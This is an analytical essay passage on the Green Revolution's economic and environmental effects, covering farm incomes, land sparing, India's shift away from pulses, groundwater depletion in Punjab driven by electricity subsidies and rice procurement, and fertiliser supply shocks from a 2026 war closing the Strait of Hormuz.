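If the first farmer used to earn 100 rupees from his crop and now earns 105, he is worse off than before if the extra inputs cost more than 5 rupees. He would still want the seeds as long as the extra inputs cost less than 30 rupees, because without the seeds he would earn only 75. Widespread adoption therefore doesn't prove that farmers were better off than before the seeds existed. The earliest adopters earned 140 rupees, because they sold 40 per cent more grain at the old price. The labourer's gain is also uncertain, because he would lose all of it if his employer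 cut his wage by 15 per cent, as Lipton and Longhurst feared.

Evenson and Gollin concluded that some farmers without the new seeds lost income, and Mantell reported that those in less favourable regions such as Sub-Saharan Africa did particularly badly. Lipton and Longhurst report that within India, wheat from Punjab lowered the price that farmers received in the poor central state of Madhya Pradesh, and that within the Philippines, rice from Central Luzon did the same to farmers on the island of Mindanao. In 1985 they thought that most poor farmers in South Asia and Africa still lived outside the areas with HYVs, and that researchers had spent too much time on small farmers inside them.

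Osmani found this argument strange, because poor farmers in South Asia almost always buy more food than they sell. A family that harvests eight sacks of rice and eats ten has to buy two, so a lower price helps it. This is a good reply for the smallest farms, but it doesn't apply to a family that sells grain to buy clothes or medicine. Some farmers both sell and buy grain. Harriss-White and Harriss describe people with no real surplus who must sell at harvest, when prices are low, to repay their loans. A general fall in prices would reduce their income at harvest but save them money when they had to buy food later in the year.

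Trade also affects who gains and who loses. According to Lipton and Longhurst, the extra grain in many countries mainly replaced imports, so people did not have much more to eat. When this happens, the price of grain falls less, which protects farmers without the seeds but means labourers gain less.

Labourers also moved from eastern Uttar Pradesh and Bihar to Punjab to work on the new crops. This slowed the rise in Punjabi wages but spread some of the benefit to much poorer states. Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka's *Modern Rice Technology and Income Distribution in Asia* (1994), which compares seven countries, found that such migration helped keep wages similar in areas with and without the new rice. Migration helps farmers less if their main income comes from their own land, because they can't take the land with them.

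### Poorer, or only further behind?

The prediction that the seeds would make the rural poor poorer was wrong for most people in the areas that adopted them, even in some places where farmers used many machines. In the Muda region of Malaysia, irrigation and HYVs arrived together and farmers switched to tractors to prepare the land, yet a study cited by Hazell and Ramasamy found that landless rice workers' real income per head rose by 97 per cent between 1967 and 1974. Some tenants and labourers did lose their land or their work, but tenancy laws and subsidised tractors explain much of that. The clearest losers from the seeds themselves were farmers who could not grow HYVs and sold more grain than they bought.

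Inequality within villages did not follow a single pattern. Chinnappa found that farmers in North Arcot at first gained about twice as much as labourers, while the later survey suggests that labourers caught up. In Punjab, George Blyn found that families with smaller farms gained proportionally more than those with larger ones. Osmani judged the evidence on inequality among farmers to be mixed, with slightly more of it pointing to a wider gap. Frankel was therefore right about many villages in the early years, but wrong about what would inevitably follow. Income surveys may also understate landowners' advantage over labourers, because they leave out the rise in land values.

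The critics were right about inequality between regions. IFPRI, which generally defends the Green Revolution, says that cheaper food and the chance to migrate rarely stopped the income gap between regions from widening. Poverty fell in India's irrigated and wetter areas but only slightly in many dry ones, and regional inequality also grew in China. David and Otsuka's finding about wages is consistent with this, since workers can move to where the jobs are while the owners of dry land still earn less from it. The gap between countries was harder to close, because a farmer in northern Nigeria could not travel to Punjab for the harvest as a labourer from Bihar could.

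## Did higher yields spare land, and which crops did they displace?

*On the potential for crop yield increases to spare land* (Villoria, 2026) reports that world crop production tripled between the early 1960s and the mid-2010s, while farmland, including pasture, grew by only 11 per cent. Borlaug argued that higher yields would leave more land for nature because farmers could grow the same food on fewer hectares. Economists call this the *Borlaug hypothesis*.

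But higher yields can also make farming more profitable, which gives farmers a reason to clear more land. This is a *rebound effect*, the extra use of a resource that occurs when greater efficiency makes it cheaper or more profitable to use. When a rebound is large enough to increase total use, economists call it the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that better steam engines had led people to burn more coal.

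### How the same yield gain can save land or use more of it

Higher yields make grain cheaper, so people buy more of it. The effect on land depends on how much more they buy. Economists measure this with the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 per cent.

Suppose that new seeds multiply yields by *g* and that the price of grain falls in proportion, to 1/*g* of what it was. If the elasticity is *e*, people buy *g*ᵉ times as much grain. Farmers need an amount of land equal to the harvest divided by the yield, so

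land afterwards ÷ land before = *g*ᵉ ÷ *g* = *g*ᵉ⁻¹.

The table shows what happens when yields rise by 20 per cent and the price therefore falls by 17 per cent.

| Elasticity of demand | Grain bought | Land used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | −17% |
| 0.3 | +6% | −12% |
| 1 | +20% | No change |
| 1.5 | +31% | +10% |

At an elasticity of 0.3, the rebound cancels a little over a quarter of the possible saving. At an elasticity above one, the rebound exceeds the possible saving, so farmers use more land than before.

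This calculation probably overstates the rebound from HYVs, because farmers also used more fertiliser and labour, so the cost of growing a tonne of grain fell by less than yields rose. Villoria notes that greater use of inputs accounted for over 80 per cent of the world's yield growth in the 1960s.

*Implications of Agricultural Productivity for Global Cropland Use and GHG Emissions* (Hertel 2012) derives the condition from a fuller model that includes land rents and purchased inputs. If an invention raises the productivity of every input equally, land use still rises only when the elasticity is above one. If it raises only the productivity of land, the threshold is usually higher. For example, if land accounts for a quarter of farmers' costs and they can't substitute other inputs for it, the elasticity must exceed four.

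### Why exporting regions differ from the world as a whole

The price elasticity of world demand for staple crops is well below the threshold of one, because people can eat only so much. About 45 per cent of crop calories go directly to people and 40 per cent to animals, and demand for meat and milk does not respond strongly to price either. Biofuels, which use only about 5 per cent of crop calories, are a possible exception. When oil is expensive, fuel producers may buy much more maize if it becomes cheaper.

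A soybean farmer in the Brazilian state of Mato Grosso is in a different position, because he can sell a larger harvest abroad without noticeably lowering the world price. Even when a whole region exports enough to lower the price, farmers elsewhere respond by growing less, which leaves more of the market to the region. Hertel gives the elasticity of demand that a region faces in an open world market as

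(*e* + (1 − *s*) × *r*) ÷ *s*,

where *e* is the world elasticity of demand, *s* is the region's share of world production, and *r* is the percentage by which other farmers cut production when the price falls by 1 per cent. Suppose that *e* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5. A region with 5.8 per cent of world production, which was Sub-Saharan Africa's share in 2001, would face an elasticity of about 13. A region with 30 per cent would face 2.2, which is still enough to make it expand.

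Most farmers who adopted the early HYVs did not sell in such an open market. Hertel and Baldos (2016), in *Attaining food and environmental security in an era of globalization*, found that even in 2006, world prices had little influence on crop prices in South Asia, China and Sub-Saharan Africa, partly because of trade barriers and, in China, the size of the home market. Where farmers could sell only within their own country, a larger harvest lowered the price and weakened the incentive to clear land.

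### Estimates of the land saved

Gollin and colleagues tested the Borlaug hypothesis using the same cross-country comparison as for incomes. For each 1 per cent they predicted HYVs would add to a country's yields, its harvested area fell relative to less exposed countries, by 1.9 per cent for food crops and 1.5 per cent for all crops. They explain that the land probably "rose by less than it otherwise would have done" rather than shrinking.

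The direction of the estimate is believable, but its size is hard to accept. For the average country, where yields were predicted to rise by 44 per cent, it implies that farmers harvested food crops from only half as much land as they would have without HYVs. Even allowing for the fact that actual yields rose by more than predicted, that saving is slightly larger than it would be if nobody had bought any extra food. Part of it may reflect geography, because many of the countries that gained most were crowded Asian ones with little land left to plough, while many African countries gained less from HYVs and had more room to expand. Harvested area is also a poor measure of how much forest farmers cleared, because it counts a field twice if it produces two crops a year.

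Simulations produce much smaller savings. Stevenson and colleagues (2013) modelled the 2004 world economy without the gains from high-yielding varieties (HYVs) and estimated that farmers would have needed another 18 to 27 million hectares. In *Adoption of improved crop varieties limited biodiversity losses, terrestrial carbon emissions*, Baldos, Cisneros-Pineda and colleagues (2025) point out that extra cropland in this model could come only from pasture or managed forest, not from untouched natural land. This restriction may have made the estimate too low.

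Baldos and colleagues built a more detailed model that divides the world's cropland into about 120,000 squares, each roughly 27 kilometres wide. They simulated farming from 1961 to 2015 with and without improved varieties of the main food crops, and found that the varieties spared 16 million hectares, with a likely range of 12 to 21 million. That area is equal to only about 1 per cent of the world's cropland, but much of the spared land was valuable habitat. They estimate that sparing it avoided 5.35 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and the loss of about 1,000 threatened species, though the species figure is very uncertain.

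Their model also shows why local studies can be misleading. Farmers generally cleared more land in the squares where the new varieties made farming more profitable. In other places, including Europe and North America, lower prices discouraged farmers from expanding, which spared more land than was cleared. A researcher who visited only the places with the new seeds might conclude that the seeds had destroyed habitat everywhere.

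The simulations give different estimates of the effect on prices, however. Baldos and colleagues found that improved varieties had lowered the world crop price by only 1.7 per cent, whereas in Evenson and Gollin's simulation food crops would have cost at least 35 per cent more without the gains from breeding. The models cover different crops and years, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Lower prices discourage farmers elsewhere from clearing land, so the estimate of 16 million hectares is less certain than its narrow range suggests.

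Villoria instead used records from 70 countries. He measured total factor productivity, or output relative to all inputs, so a farmer who adds fertiliser does not automatically count as more productive. He estimates that a 1 per cent rise in productivity worldwide reduces cropland by 0.34 per cent, and that without any productivity growth between 1991 and 2010, farmers would have needed another 173 million hectares. This figure is much larger than the others partly because it covers every source of productivity growth, including genetically modified crops and economic reforms in China and Brazil, so it isn't an estimate of the Green Revolution's effect alone.

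In most of the 70 countries, higher productivity did not reduce the country's own cropland. India, China, Pakistan and Bangladesh were among the few where it appeared to. Doubling productivity in Canada, a large exporter, would increase cropland there by about 30 per cent and reduce it abroad by only about 1 per cent.

### When better farming clears more forest

World cropland can also expand when yields rise in a region that starts with low yields and has plenty of land. Purdue University's *Agricultural revolution in Africa could increase global carbon emissions* (2014) describes a study in which Hertel, Navin Ramankutty and Uris Baldos compared past Green Revolutions with a possible African one. They found that those in Asia, Latin America and the Middle East had clearly saved land. If Africa had a similar revolution between 2025 and 2050 and sold its crops in an integrated world market,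 world cropland could grow by an extra 1.8 million hectares. If markets remained as divided as in the past, the African revolution would reduce emissions from clearing land.

Hertel's earlier paper explains the difference. If farmers everywhere respond to prices in the same way, gains in one region increase world cropland when

*e* > *y* × (1 + *r*) − *r*,

where *y* is the region's yield divided by the world average. A region with average yields has a threshold of one, as before. Sub-Saharan yields were about 60 per cent of the average, so if *r* is 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.4. An African farmer who takes over a foreign competitor's sales needs about 1.7 hectares to replace one average hectare. Hertel and his co-authors expect the problem to fade if African yields keep rising, which Villoria says would take roughly 20 years.

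This has happened in Brazil. Villoria describes research by Jeddi and DePaula on farmers there who began growing two crops a year on the same field, usually soybeans followed by maize. On the agricultural frontier, where land was cheap, double cropping caused 44 per cent of the new cropland, or 5.5 million hectares. It had no significant effect in long-settled farming areas. The effect also depends on the type of invention. In central Indonesia, better irrigation for lowland rice drew workers away from the forest edge, while hand tractors freed them to clear more forest.

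These cases support the view that much of the outcome depends on institutions, because a government can protect a forest before farming beside it becomes profitable. Villoria recommends protected areas, land-use zoning and satellite monitoring. But rules that cover only one place or crop may just move the damage, as when restrictions on Brazilian soybeans pushed farmers into regions where the restrictions didn't apply.

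Studies of the original Green Revolution that use very different methods agree that HYVs reduced the total area farmers needed, but they disagree on how much. In the simulations, farmers clear extra land where the seeds arrive, but this result comes from assumptions about how farmers respond to profits. Researchers could check it against old maps and aerial photographs of districts that adopted HYVs at different times.

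### Why India grew fewer pulses and millets

Farmers also changed what they grew on existing farmland. Shiva complained that people counted the added wheat and forgot the crops it replaced. Gollin and colleagues' results partly support her, because across developing countries, crops with high-yielding varieties gained area relative to other crops.

In India, the displaced crops included millets and pulses (lentils, chickpeas and other dried peas and beans). The country harvested roughly as many pulses in 2000 as in 1960, but its population had more than doubled, so production per person fell by more than half. In much of the country, pulse production lagged behind population growth more than it shrank. Farmers in Punjab, where wheat and rice became most profitable, gave up pulses to a much greater extent.

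Improved varieties of wheat and rice arrived long before those of pulses, as well as those of millet. The international research centres released their first improved lentils in 1980, chickpeas in 1984, and pigeon peas in 1991 or later. By 1984, at the average rate that Gollin and colleagues estimated, HYVs had raised wheat yields by about 30 per cent relative to crops without them. Improved varieties then added only about 0.7 percentage points a year to the growth of pulse yields, compared with 1.3 for cereals, so pulses never caught up.

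The Indian government also began guaranteeing wheat and rice prices around the time the new seeds arrived. Suppose a farmer's wheat yield rises by 30 per cent. If the larger national harvest lowers the price by 15 per cent, he earns only about 10 per cent more from each hectare (1.30 × 0.85 = 1.105). If the government keeps the price where it was, he earns the full 30 per cent more and has a much stronger reason to replace his chickpeas with wheat. When the government buys any amount at a fixed price, he is in the same position as the soybean exporter in Mato Grosso. But Punjab had little spare land to clear, so wheat and rice expanded mostly onto land that had grown other crops.

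The seeds alone would probably have caused some of the shift, since Gollin and colleagues found a similar shift on average across countries with many different farm policies. As with yields, though, their comparison can't fully separate the effect of the seeds from the effect of policies that favoured the same crops. Millets might have declined anyway, because many people switch to rice and wheat when they can afford to, and Indian ration shops sold both cheaply.

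The effect on diets is harder to judge. Pulses provide protein and iron, and many millets contain more iron than polished rice, so a family that replaces them with cheap rice can get enough calories but too few vitamins and minerals. But a family that spends less on grain has more money for milk and vegetables. The fall in infant deaths that von der Goltz and colleagues found already accounts for any infant deaths caused by changed diets, but their study did not measure anaemia among the children who survived.

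Researchers could separate the effect of the seeds from that of the price guarantees by comparing Punjab with districts where farmers adopted the new wheat but the government bought little of it. If the area planted with pulses shrank as much in those districts, the seeds were mainly responsible. Researchers could then use India's long-running household surveys to check whether families in each group ate fewer pulses or bought pulses grown elsewhere, and whether cheaper grain led them to buy more of other nutritious foods.

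## Groundwater depletion and how far the new crops caused it

Farmers in Punjab replaced pulses, which can grow with little water, with wheat and rice. The new high-yielding varieties also needed water at the right time, and farmers could not count on rain or canals to supply it. They drilled tube wells, which are narrow pipes sunk into an aquifer, a layer of sand or rock that holds water. Asoka, Gleeson and colleagues report in *Relative contribution of monsoon precipitation and pumping to changes in groundwater storage* that India's annual groundwater pumping rose from 10–20 cubic kilometres in 1950 to 240–260 in 2009.

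Farmers paid for many of India's shallow tube wells themselves. In *Electricity Prices, Groundwater, and Agriculture*, Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe (2019) report that individuals owned about 95 per cent of these wells around the year 2000, and that most owners had used neither loans nor government money.

Rice uses far more water than wheat. It grows in flooded fields through the hot summer, and Punjab normally gets only about 44 cm of rain between June and September, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026). Farmers there had grown little rice before the 1960s. They took it up because the new varieties yielded well under irrigation and the government promised to buy the harvest, which made rice the safest summer crop. *Solving groundwater depletion in India while achieving food security* identifies the rotation of summer rice and winter wheat as a main contributor to India's most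 severe groundwater depletion.

The Indian government began subsidising farm electricity in the 1960s to encourage irrigation, and by 1978 farming's share of energy use had risen from 3 to 14 per cent. At first the state electricity boards metered each farm. As wells multiplied, meters became too expensive to install and read, so the boards switched to a flat monthly fee based on pump size. In 1977 a party in Andhra Pradesh promised farmers free power during its election campaign, and by the 1980s such promises were common. Some states, including Punjab, later stopped charging farmers for power altogether.

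### Why one more hour of pumping costs the farmer nothing

In Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe's data, the electricity boards spent about 190 rupees a month to supply each horsepower of pump, and farmers paid a flat fee of about 55. A farmer with a four-horsepower pump would therefore pay about 220 rupees a month whether he ran it for 50 hours or 250. One more hour would cost the board about 3 rupees and the farmer nothing, so he would have a reason to keep pumping as long as the extra water added anything to his crop.

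Metering the power would solve only part of the problem. An aquifer is a *common-pool resource*, meaning many people can draw on it and each user leaves less for the others. Indian landowners face no legal limit on how much they pump. A farmer who leaves water in the ground cannot save it for himself, because his neighbours can pump it out.

Suppose 100 farmers share an aquifer, and one more hour of pumping adds 5 rupees to a farmer's harvest. The electricity costs 3 rupees to supply, and the lower water table will cost the 100 farmers 4 rupees in total, so the extra hour causes a net loss of 2 rupees. But the farmer who pumps bears only 0.04 rupees of the water-table cost, so he gains 4.96 rupees if power is free and still gains 1.96 if he pays its full cost. He would stop only if the price also covered the harm to his neighbours.

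Economists recommend that price, according to VoxDev's *Do India's farmers use too much water?*, but in 2018 India instead spent $14 billion subsidising farm power. The states limit pumping mainly by rationing electricity to certain hours of the day, so free power doesn't lead to unlimited pumping, though farmers can respond to short hours by installing bigger pumps.

### How fast the water is disappearing

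An aquifer loses water when people pump out more than rain, rivers and leaking canals put back. The water table then falls by

net loss of water ÷ share of the ground that is drainable pore space.

Suppose an area loses a layer of water 10 cm deep each year, and 15 per cent of the ground is pore space that can drain. The water table falls by 10 ÷ 0.15, or about 67 cm a year. Figures for the same aquifer can therefore be very different depending on whether they measure the depth of water lost or the fall in the water table.

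In Punjab the water table fell by an average of 8.91 metres between 2000 and 2019, according to *Emerging Issues and Potential Opportunities in the Rice–Wheat Cropping System*. That is about 47 cm a year, equivalent to a layer of water about 7 cm deep if the pore space is again 15 per cent.

A well measures groundwater at one spot, but a pair of satellites called GRACE can detect changes across a whole region. One satellite follows the other around the Earth, about 480 km up. When the first approaches an area with more mass, the stronger gravity pulls it slightly farther ahead of the second. If farmers pump water out of an aquifer, the area has less mass and this effect is weaker. Scientists subtract changes in soil moisture, lakes and other stores of water from the total change in mass, and attribute the rest to groundwater.

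Rodell, Velicogna and Famiglietti used this method for Rajasthan, Punjab and Haryana, including Delhi, in *Satellite-based estimates of groundwater depletion in India* (2009). They found that the region was losing 4 ± 1 cm of water a year. Between 2002 and 2008 it lost more than 26 cubic miles (about 108 cubic kilometres), which The Driller, a trade magazine, compared to three times the capacity of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir in the United States. The researchers also checked whether lakes, vegetation or Himalayan glaciers could explain the change, and *Satellite data explains vanishing India groundwater* (2009) reports that human use was the only influence they could not rule out.

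Later studies confirm the decline but cover different areas. Tiwari, Wahr and Swenson's *Dwindling groundwater resources in northern India* (2009) put the loss at 54 cubic kilometres a year, about three times Rodell's rate, but across a much larger region. Asoka and colleagues found that northern India lost about 2 cm of water a year between 2002 and 2013. In most of the northern wells they studied, the water table fell by 15 to 25 cm a year between 1996 and 2013, equivalent to 2 to 4 cm of water assuming 15 per cent pore space. These two very different methods give similar results, but neither can show how much water the region had already lost before the 1990s.

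India's official figures are less alarming for the country as a whole. The Central Ground Water Board's *Dynamic Groundwater Resources Assessment, 2025* estimates that people extract 247 cubic kilometres of groundwater a year, or 61 per cent of what they could take without exceeding the yearly supply. Of the 6,762 areas assessed, 73 per cent are "safe" and 11 per cent are "over-exploited", according to Vikaspedia's *Dynamic Groundwater Resources of India*. The national total hides local shortages, because spare water in Bihar does not refill wells in Punjab. A national total for the water that data centres use can hide local shortages too.

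In July 2026 a minister told parliament that Punjab's groundwater recharge was 18.6 cubic kilometres a year, that 16.8 of this was available to extract, and that actual extraction was 56 per cent above that limit (Punjabi Jagran, 2026). These figures imply that extraction was about 26.2 cubic kilometres a year, 7.6 more than the recharge. Spread over Punjab's 50,000 square kilometres, the shortfall is about 15 cm of water a year, twice the loss implied by the fall in the water table. The two figures cover different years, and a falling water table can draw in water from rivers and neighbouring areas. Officials have also traditionally estimated pumping by multiplying the number of wells by a typical amount per well, which may be inaccurate.

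The journalist Vivek Mishra reports in *Punjab’s groundwater crisis* that a newer assessment puts extraction in Punjab at 52 per cent above the limit, and that farming accounts for about 95 per cent of this extraction. The number of over-exploited blocks (subdivisions of a district) fell from 115 to 110 in two years. Bajwa (2026), in *Punjab groundwater crisis eases as over-exploited blocks fall from 115 to 110*, links this to greater use of canal water. The improvement may not last, because Punjab's monsoon rainfall in 2026 was 41 per cent below normal.

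### Who pays when the water table falls

The cheapest pumps are suction pumps, which sit at the surface and lower the pressure in the pipe so that the atmosphere pushes the water up. The atmosphere can lift water about 10 metres at most, and in practice these pumps stop working at about 8. For deeper water, a farmer needs a submersible pump, which pushes the water up from below and costs much more. In Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe's data, a deep tube well cost about $1,500 to build, twice as much as a shallow one.

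Sekhri (2014), in *Wells, Water, and Welfare*, used this limit as a natural experiment. She compared villages in Uttar Pradesh where the water table was just above 8 metres with villages where it was just below, which IFPRI describes as otherwise quite similar. Poverty was 9 to 10 per cent higher where farmers needed the expensive pumps, and disputes over irrigation water were 25 per cent more common. The study measures only the effect of crossing that depth, so it can't show the harm from a further fall in Punjab, where the water is now 300 feet (about 90 metres) down in places.

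Blakeslee, Fishman and Srinivasan (2020), in *Way Down in the Hole*, compared Indian farmers whose access to groundwater differed because of the rock beneath them. When wells failed, farm income and wealth fell steeply and did not recover. Small farmers in Asia had mostly caught up with large ones in planting high-yielding varieties, but a falling water table can put them behind again, because farmers who can afford deeper wells can keep pumping after their neighbours' wells dry up.

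Future harvests are also at risk. Winter crops depend heavily on groundwater and make up 44 per cent of the land India plants with food grains each year. Meha Jain and her colleagues combined satellite images of winter crops with census records of irrigation in more than 500,000 villages. Erickson, in *Indian agriculture*, summarises their estimates of how much winter cropland India could lose:

| If farmers lose groundwater in over-exploited areas | Loss nationwide | Loss in the worst-affected areas |
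|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaces it | 20% | 68% |
| Canals replace it | 7% | 24% |

The researchers think it very unlikely that nothing would replace the groundwater, and include that case only as an upper limit. The canal estimate may be more useful, though it assumes that villages switching to canals would plant as much as villages that already use them. Canals also favour nearby farmers, and they carry less water in dry years, when farmers need it most. The estimates of higher yields and incomes up to 2010 do not subtract these future losses.

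Fertiliser and pesticides that wash off fields have also harmed people. Elizabeth Brainerd and Nidhiya Menon (2014), in *Seasonal effects of water quality*, combined Indian records of chemicals in water with surveys of children's health. Farmers in states that mainly grow summer crops apply fertiliser at different times of year from farmers in states that mainly grow winter crops. Children whose mothers conceived when levels of farm chemicals in the water were high were more likely to die as infants and tended to be shorter and lighter for their age. The effect was largest among the children of poor, uneducated women in the countryside. Food supplies and disease also vary with the season, but they are a less likely explanation because the study compared states with different planting times. The finding is consistent with von der Goltz and colleagues, whose estimate of fewer infant deaths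 already includes harm from chemicals. It means the seeds could have saved more lives if less fertiliser and pesticide had reached the water.

### Seeds, cheap power, rice purchases or weak monsoons?

Researchers who have examined the well and satellite data agree that north-west India is depleting its groundwater, but they still disagree about how much each cause has contributed.

Reduced rainfall explains part of the depletion. Mishra, Dangar and colleagues estimate that northern India lost 450 cubic kilometres of groundwater between 2002 and 2021 (*Summer Monsoon Drying Accelerates India's Groundwater Depletion Under Climate Change*, 2024). They report that summer rainfall there fell by about 8 per cent between 1951 and 2021, and that winters became warmer. When the monsoon is weak, less water reaches the aquifer and farmers pump more to save their crops.

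Asoka and colleagues tried to separate the effects of pumping and rainfall on groundwater. In north-west India, changes in pumping explained 38 per cent of the variation in groundwater and changes in rainfall explained 29 per cent. Rainfall also explained 65 per cent of the variation in pumping, so some of the effect of pumping was indirectly an effect of rainfall. In southern India, rainfall and groundwater both increased, and rainfall explained 64 per cent of the variation in groundwater.

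These percentages mostly describe why groundwater falls faster in some years than in others, not how much each factor contributed to the long-term decline. If farmers pumped exactly 10 cm too much every year, pumping would cause the entire long-term decline but explain none of the variation. The pumping figures also come from a model of how much irrigation crops need, so their link with rainfall is partly built in.

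Weaker monsoon rains have probably made the depletion worse, but by a rough calculation they can't explain all of it. If Punjab's rainfall has fallen by the same 8 per cent as northern India's, the state gets about 4 cm less rain each summer. Even if all of that water would have reached the aquifer, it would be less than the 7 to 15 cm that Punjab loses each year.

Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe provide the most direct evidence on electricity subsidies. They compared changes in groundwater use between 1995 and 2004 across districts in 13 states as each state changed its electricity fee. A 10 per cent higher fee reduced extraction by 1.8 per cent. When the fee fell by 113 rupees per horsepower, a typical difference in their data, a district was about 10 percentage points more likely to use over 75 per cent of its yearly recharge. The effect on a district's chance of using more than its whole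 recharge was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Cheaper power also raised farm output, as governments intended, and nearly all of the increase came from rice and cotton, which need a lot of water.

By this estimate, halving the subsidy through a higher monthly fee would reduce extraction in an average district by about 12 per cent, and ending it would reduce extraction by about 24 per cent. Punjab would need a cut of about 34 per cent just to reach the official limit. But the estimate probably understates the effect of charging for power by the hour. The study's extraction figures came from the number of wells, so it could measure whether higher fees discouraged farmers from installing pumps or expanding their wells, but could not detect changes in how long they ran their pumps. No state in the period charged most farmers for each extra hour. Punjab's farmers might respond much more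 to an hourly price than the average farmer did to a monthly fee.

The effect of government rice purchases is harder to measure, because Punjab's farmers had a guaranteed buyer and cheap power at the same time. *The Impact of Electricity Subsidies on Groundwater Extraction and Agricultural Production* compared districts with different underground conditions and found that the power subsidy led farmers to plant more rice. They would have had less reason to do so if rice had been hard to sell, so each policy probably made the other more damaging.

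The seeds made this pumping worthwhile, because a farmer whose tall rice fell over when fertilised would have gained much less from a tube well. But HYVs spread across most of India, and most of the country's groundwater is not over-exploited, so the seeds did not cause depletion everywhere. This comparison is imperfect, since many of the areas that are not over-exploited also get more rain. Farmers in California and on the American High Plains have also depleted aquifers, without India's free power or rice purchases, which suggests that unrestricted pumping can be enough to cause depletion in a dry region.

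As with the credit for larger harvests, there is no single correct way to divide the blame. If removing either the new rice or cheap power would have kept pumping in Punjab within the yearly recharge, then either change alone would have prevented the whole loss. The practical question is which cause a government could have changed while giving up the least. India could have kept the wheat and most of the extra food while charging for power and buying less rice from its driest farmland, so the evidence favours blaming policy over the view that the seeds made depletion inevitable.

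The new seeds may also have helped bring about the electricity subsidy. Badiani-Magnusson and Jessoe describe how farmers organised politically as their profits grew, and how parties then competed for their votes by offering cheap electricity. Hayami and Ruttan expected profitable technology to create pressure for better institutions, but in this case it led farmers to press for a subsidy that damaged the groundwater supply the new crops depended on.

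### Remedies that save water, and some that only appear to

Metering pumps and charging by the hour would give farmers a reason to switch them off. India's 2003 electricity law requires meters for all users, but farmers who rely on cheap power resist paying more. *Can cash incentives modify groundwater pumping behaviors?* (Mitra, Balasubramanya and Brouwer, 2023) describes an experiment that instead paid farmers in Punjab to pump less. Such payments don't make farmers poorer, but they still require meters, and neighbours outside the scheme can pump the water that participants save.

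Better irrigation equipment may save less groundwater than it seems to. Suppose a farmer pumps 150 cm of water onto his rice over a season, of which 90 cm evaporates or passes through the plants into the air and 60 cm seeps back into the aquifer. If new equipment lets him pump only 100 cm, but 90 cm still goes into the air, just 10 cm seeps back. He pumps a third less water and uses less electricity, but the aquifer loses 90 cm in both cases. Asoka and colleagues warn that sprinklers and drip irrigation may reduce how much water returns to the ground in this way. Sowing rice directly in the field, instead of transplanting seedlings into flooded ground, may also save less than it seems to. *Re-designing irrigated intensive cereal systems through bundling precision agronomic innovations* cites earlier data in which one form of this method also reduced yields by 10 per cent.

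To reduce evaporation, Punjab's Preservation of Subsoil Water Act of 2009 banned farmers from transplanting rice before 10 June. Many had been transplanting in May, when the air is hot and dry and the monsoon is still weeks away, so their flooded fields lost a great deal of water. The ban was easier to enforce than a limit on pumping because inspectors can see from the road whether a field has been planted.

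But rice planted later ripens later, and farmers have to sow wheat by about mid-November to get a good yield. Harvesting machines leave straw and stubble, and burning is the fastest and cheapest way to clear the field. The law shortened the time between the two crops, which pushed the fires into late October and November, when cool, still air traps smoke over Delhi and the surrounding plain. Balwinder-Singh and colleagues (2019, Nature Sustainability) linked the groundwater laws in Punjab and neighbouring Haryana to later, more concentrated fires. Farmers had burned straw before 2009, but the law made the smoke more harmful. The water table continued to fall, though it might have fallen faster without the law.

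Growing less rice would save water without shortening the time before wheat is sown. Dangar and Mishra (2024), in *Groundwater sustainability in India through nonrice-dominated cropping pattern*, conclude that a shift away from rice could make groundwater use in northern India sustainable. Farmers are unlikely to switch while rice is the crop with a guaranteed buyer. *Solving groundwater depletion in India while achieving food security* therefore recommends reforming what the government buys and where. If the government bought more rice from wetter states and offered Punjab's farmers a reliable price for maize or pulses, the country could keep its food reserves while using less of Punjab's water. The wetter states would need storage and buyers like those Punjab has built up over decades, and Punjab's farmers would want to know that the new price would last.

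## Did farmers and governments become dependent?

Punjab's farmers find it hard to give up rice because the government guarantees to buy it. Critics of the Green Revolution call this dependence. They also use the word for farmers who must buy fertiliser every season, countries that rely on foreign breeders, and regions that plant the same few varieties.

Relying on purchased goods is often ordinary trade. A baker needs flour, but he can buy it from many mills and earns more than he would without it. Dependence becomes harmful when someone else can cut off the supply or change its terms and the buyer has no other source, especially if he has given up whatever he relied on before.

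### Fertiliser and the Iran war

A farmer who can't get fertiliser for one season will harvest less than usual, but probably not much less than the old varieties would have given him. A country has more to lose, because it can't feed today's population on the harvests of the 1960s. Its dependence is harmful if a few sellers can decide how much fertiliser it gets.

The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, has tested this. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Gulf factories use natural gas to make urea, a nitrogen fertiliser. Arita, Wang and Glauber estimate in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* that the closure cut off urea exports of about 21 million tonnes a year and put about a third of the world's seaborne fertiliser trade at risk. By April the price of urea had roughly doubled.

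China, Russia, Turkey and Egypt were also limiting fertiliser exports to protect their own markets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Global Fertiliser Trade Drops 30% Amid Mideast War* (2026). In Arita and colleagues' model, if Russia, Egypt and Indonesia withheld another 3.5 million tonnes of urea, about 7 per cent of world trade, the price would rise by a further $134 a tonne. If China, Indonesia and Egypt instead returned to their earlier export levels, the price would fall below its pre-war level by early 2027. A few governments therefore have a lot of power over what everyone else pays.

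India needs about 39 million tonnes of urea a year and makes about three-quarters of it, according to Hindustan Times' *India’s fertiliser supplies for Rabi season remain on track* (2026). Even this domestic production depends on imports, because Indian factories use imported gas, and CSIS's *Chokepoint* warned that the war threatened the gas supply too. Urea cost about $465 a tonne before the war. If India had to import 10 million tonnes at twice that price, it would pay an extra $4.7 billion.

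Indian farmers hardly notice such increases, because the government fixes the retail price of urea and pays the difference. But when they don't cut back, farmers elsewhere have to cut back more. Suppose world trade in urea falls from 50 million tonnes to 40 million, and India normally buys 10 million. If all importers cut back equally, each would buy 20 per cent less. If India keeps buying 10 million tonnes, the amount left for the others falls from 40 million to 30 million, a cut of 25 per cent. Arita and colleagues expect farmers in Brazil and Southeast Asia to make most of the adjustment.

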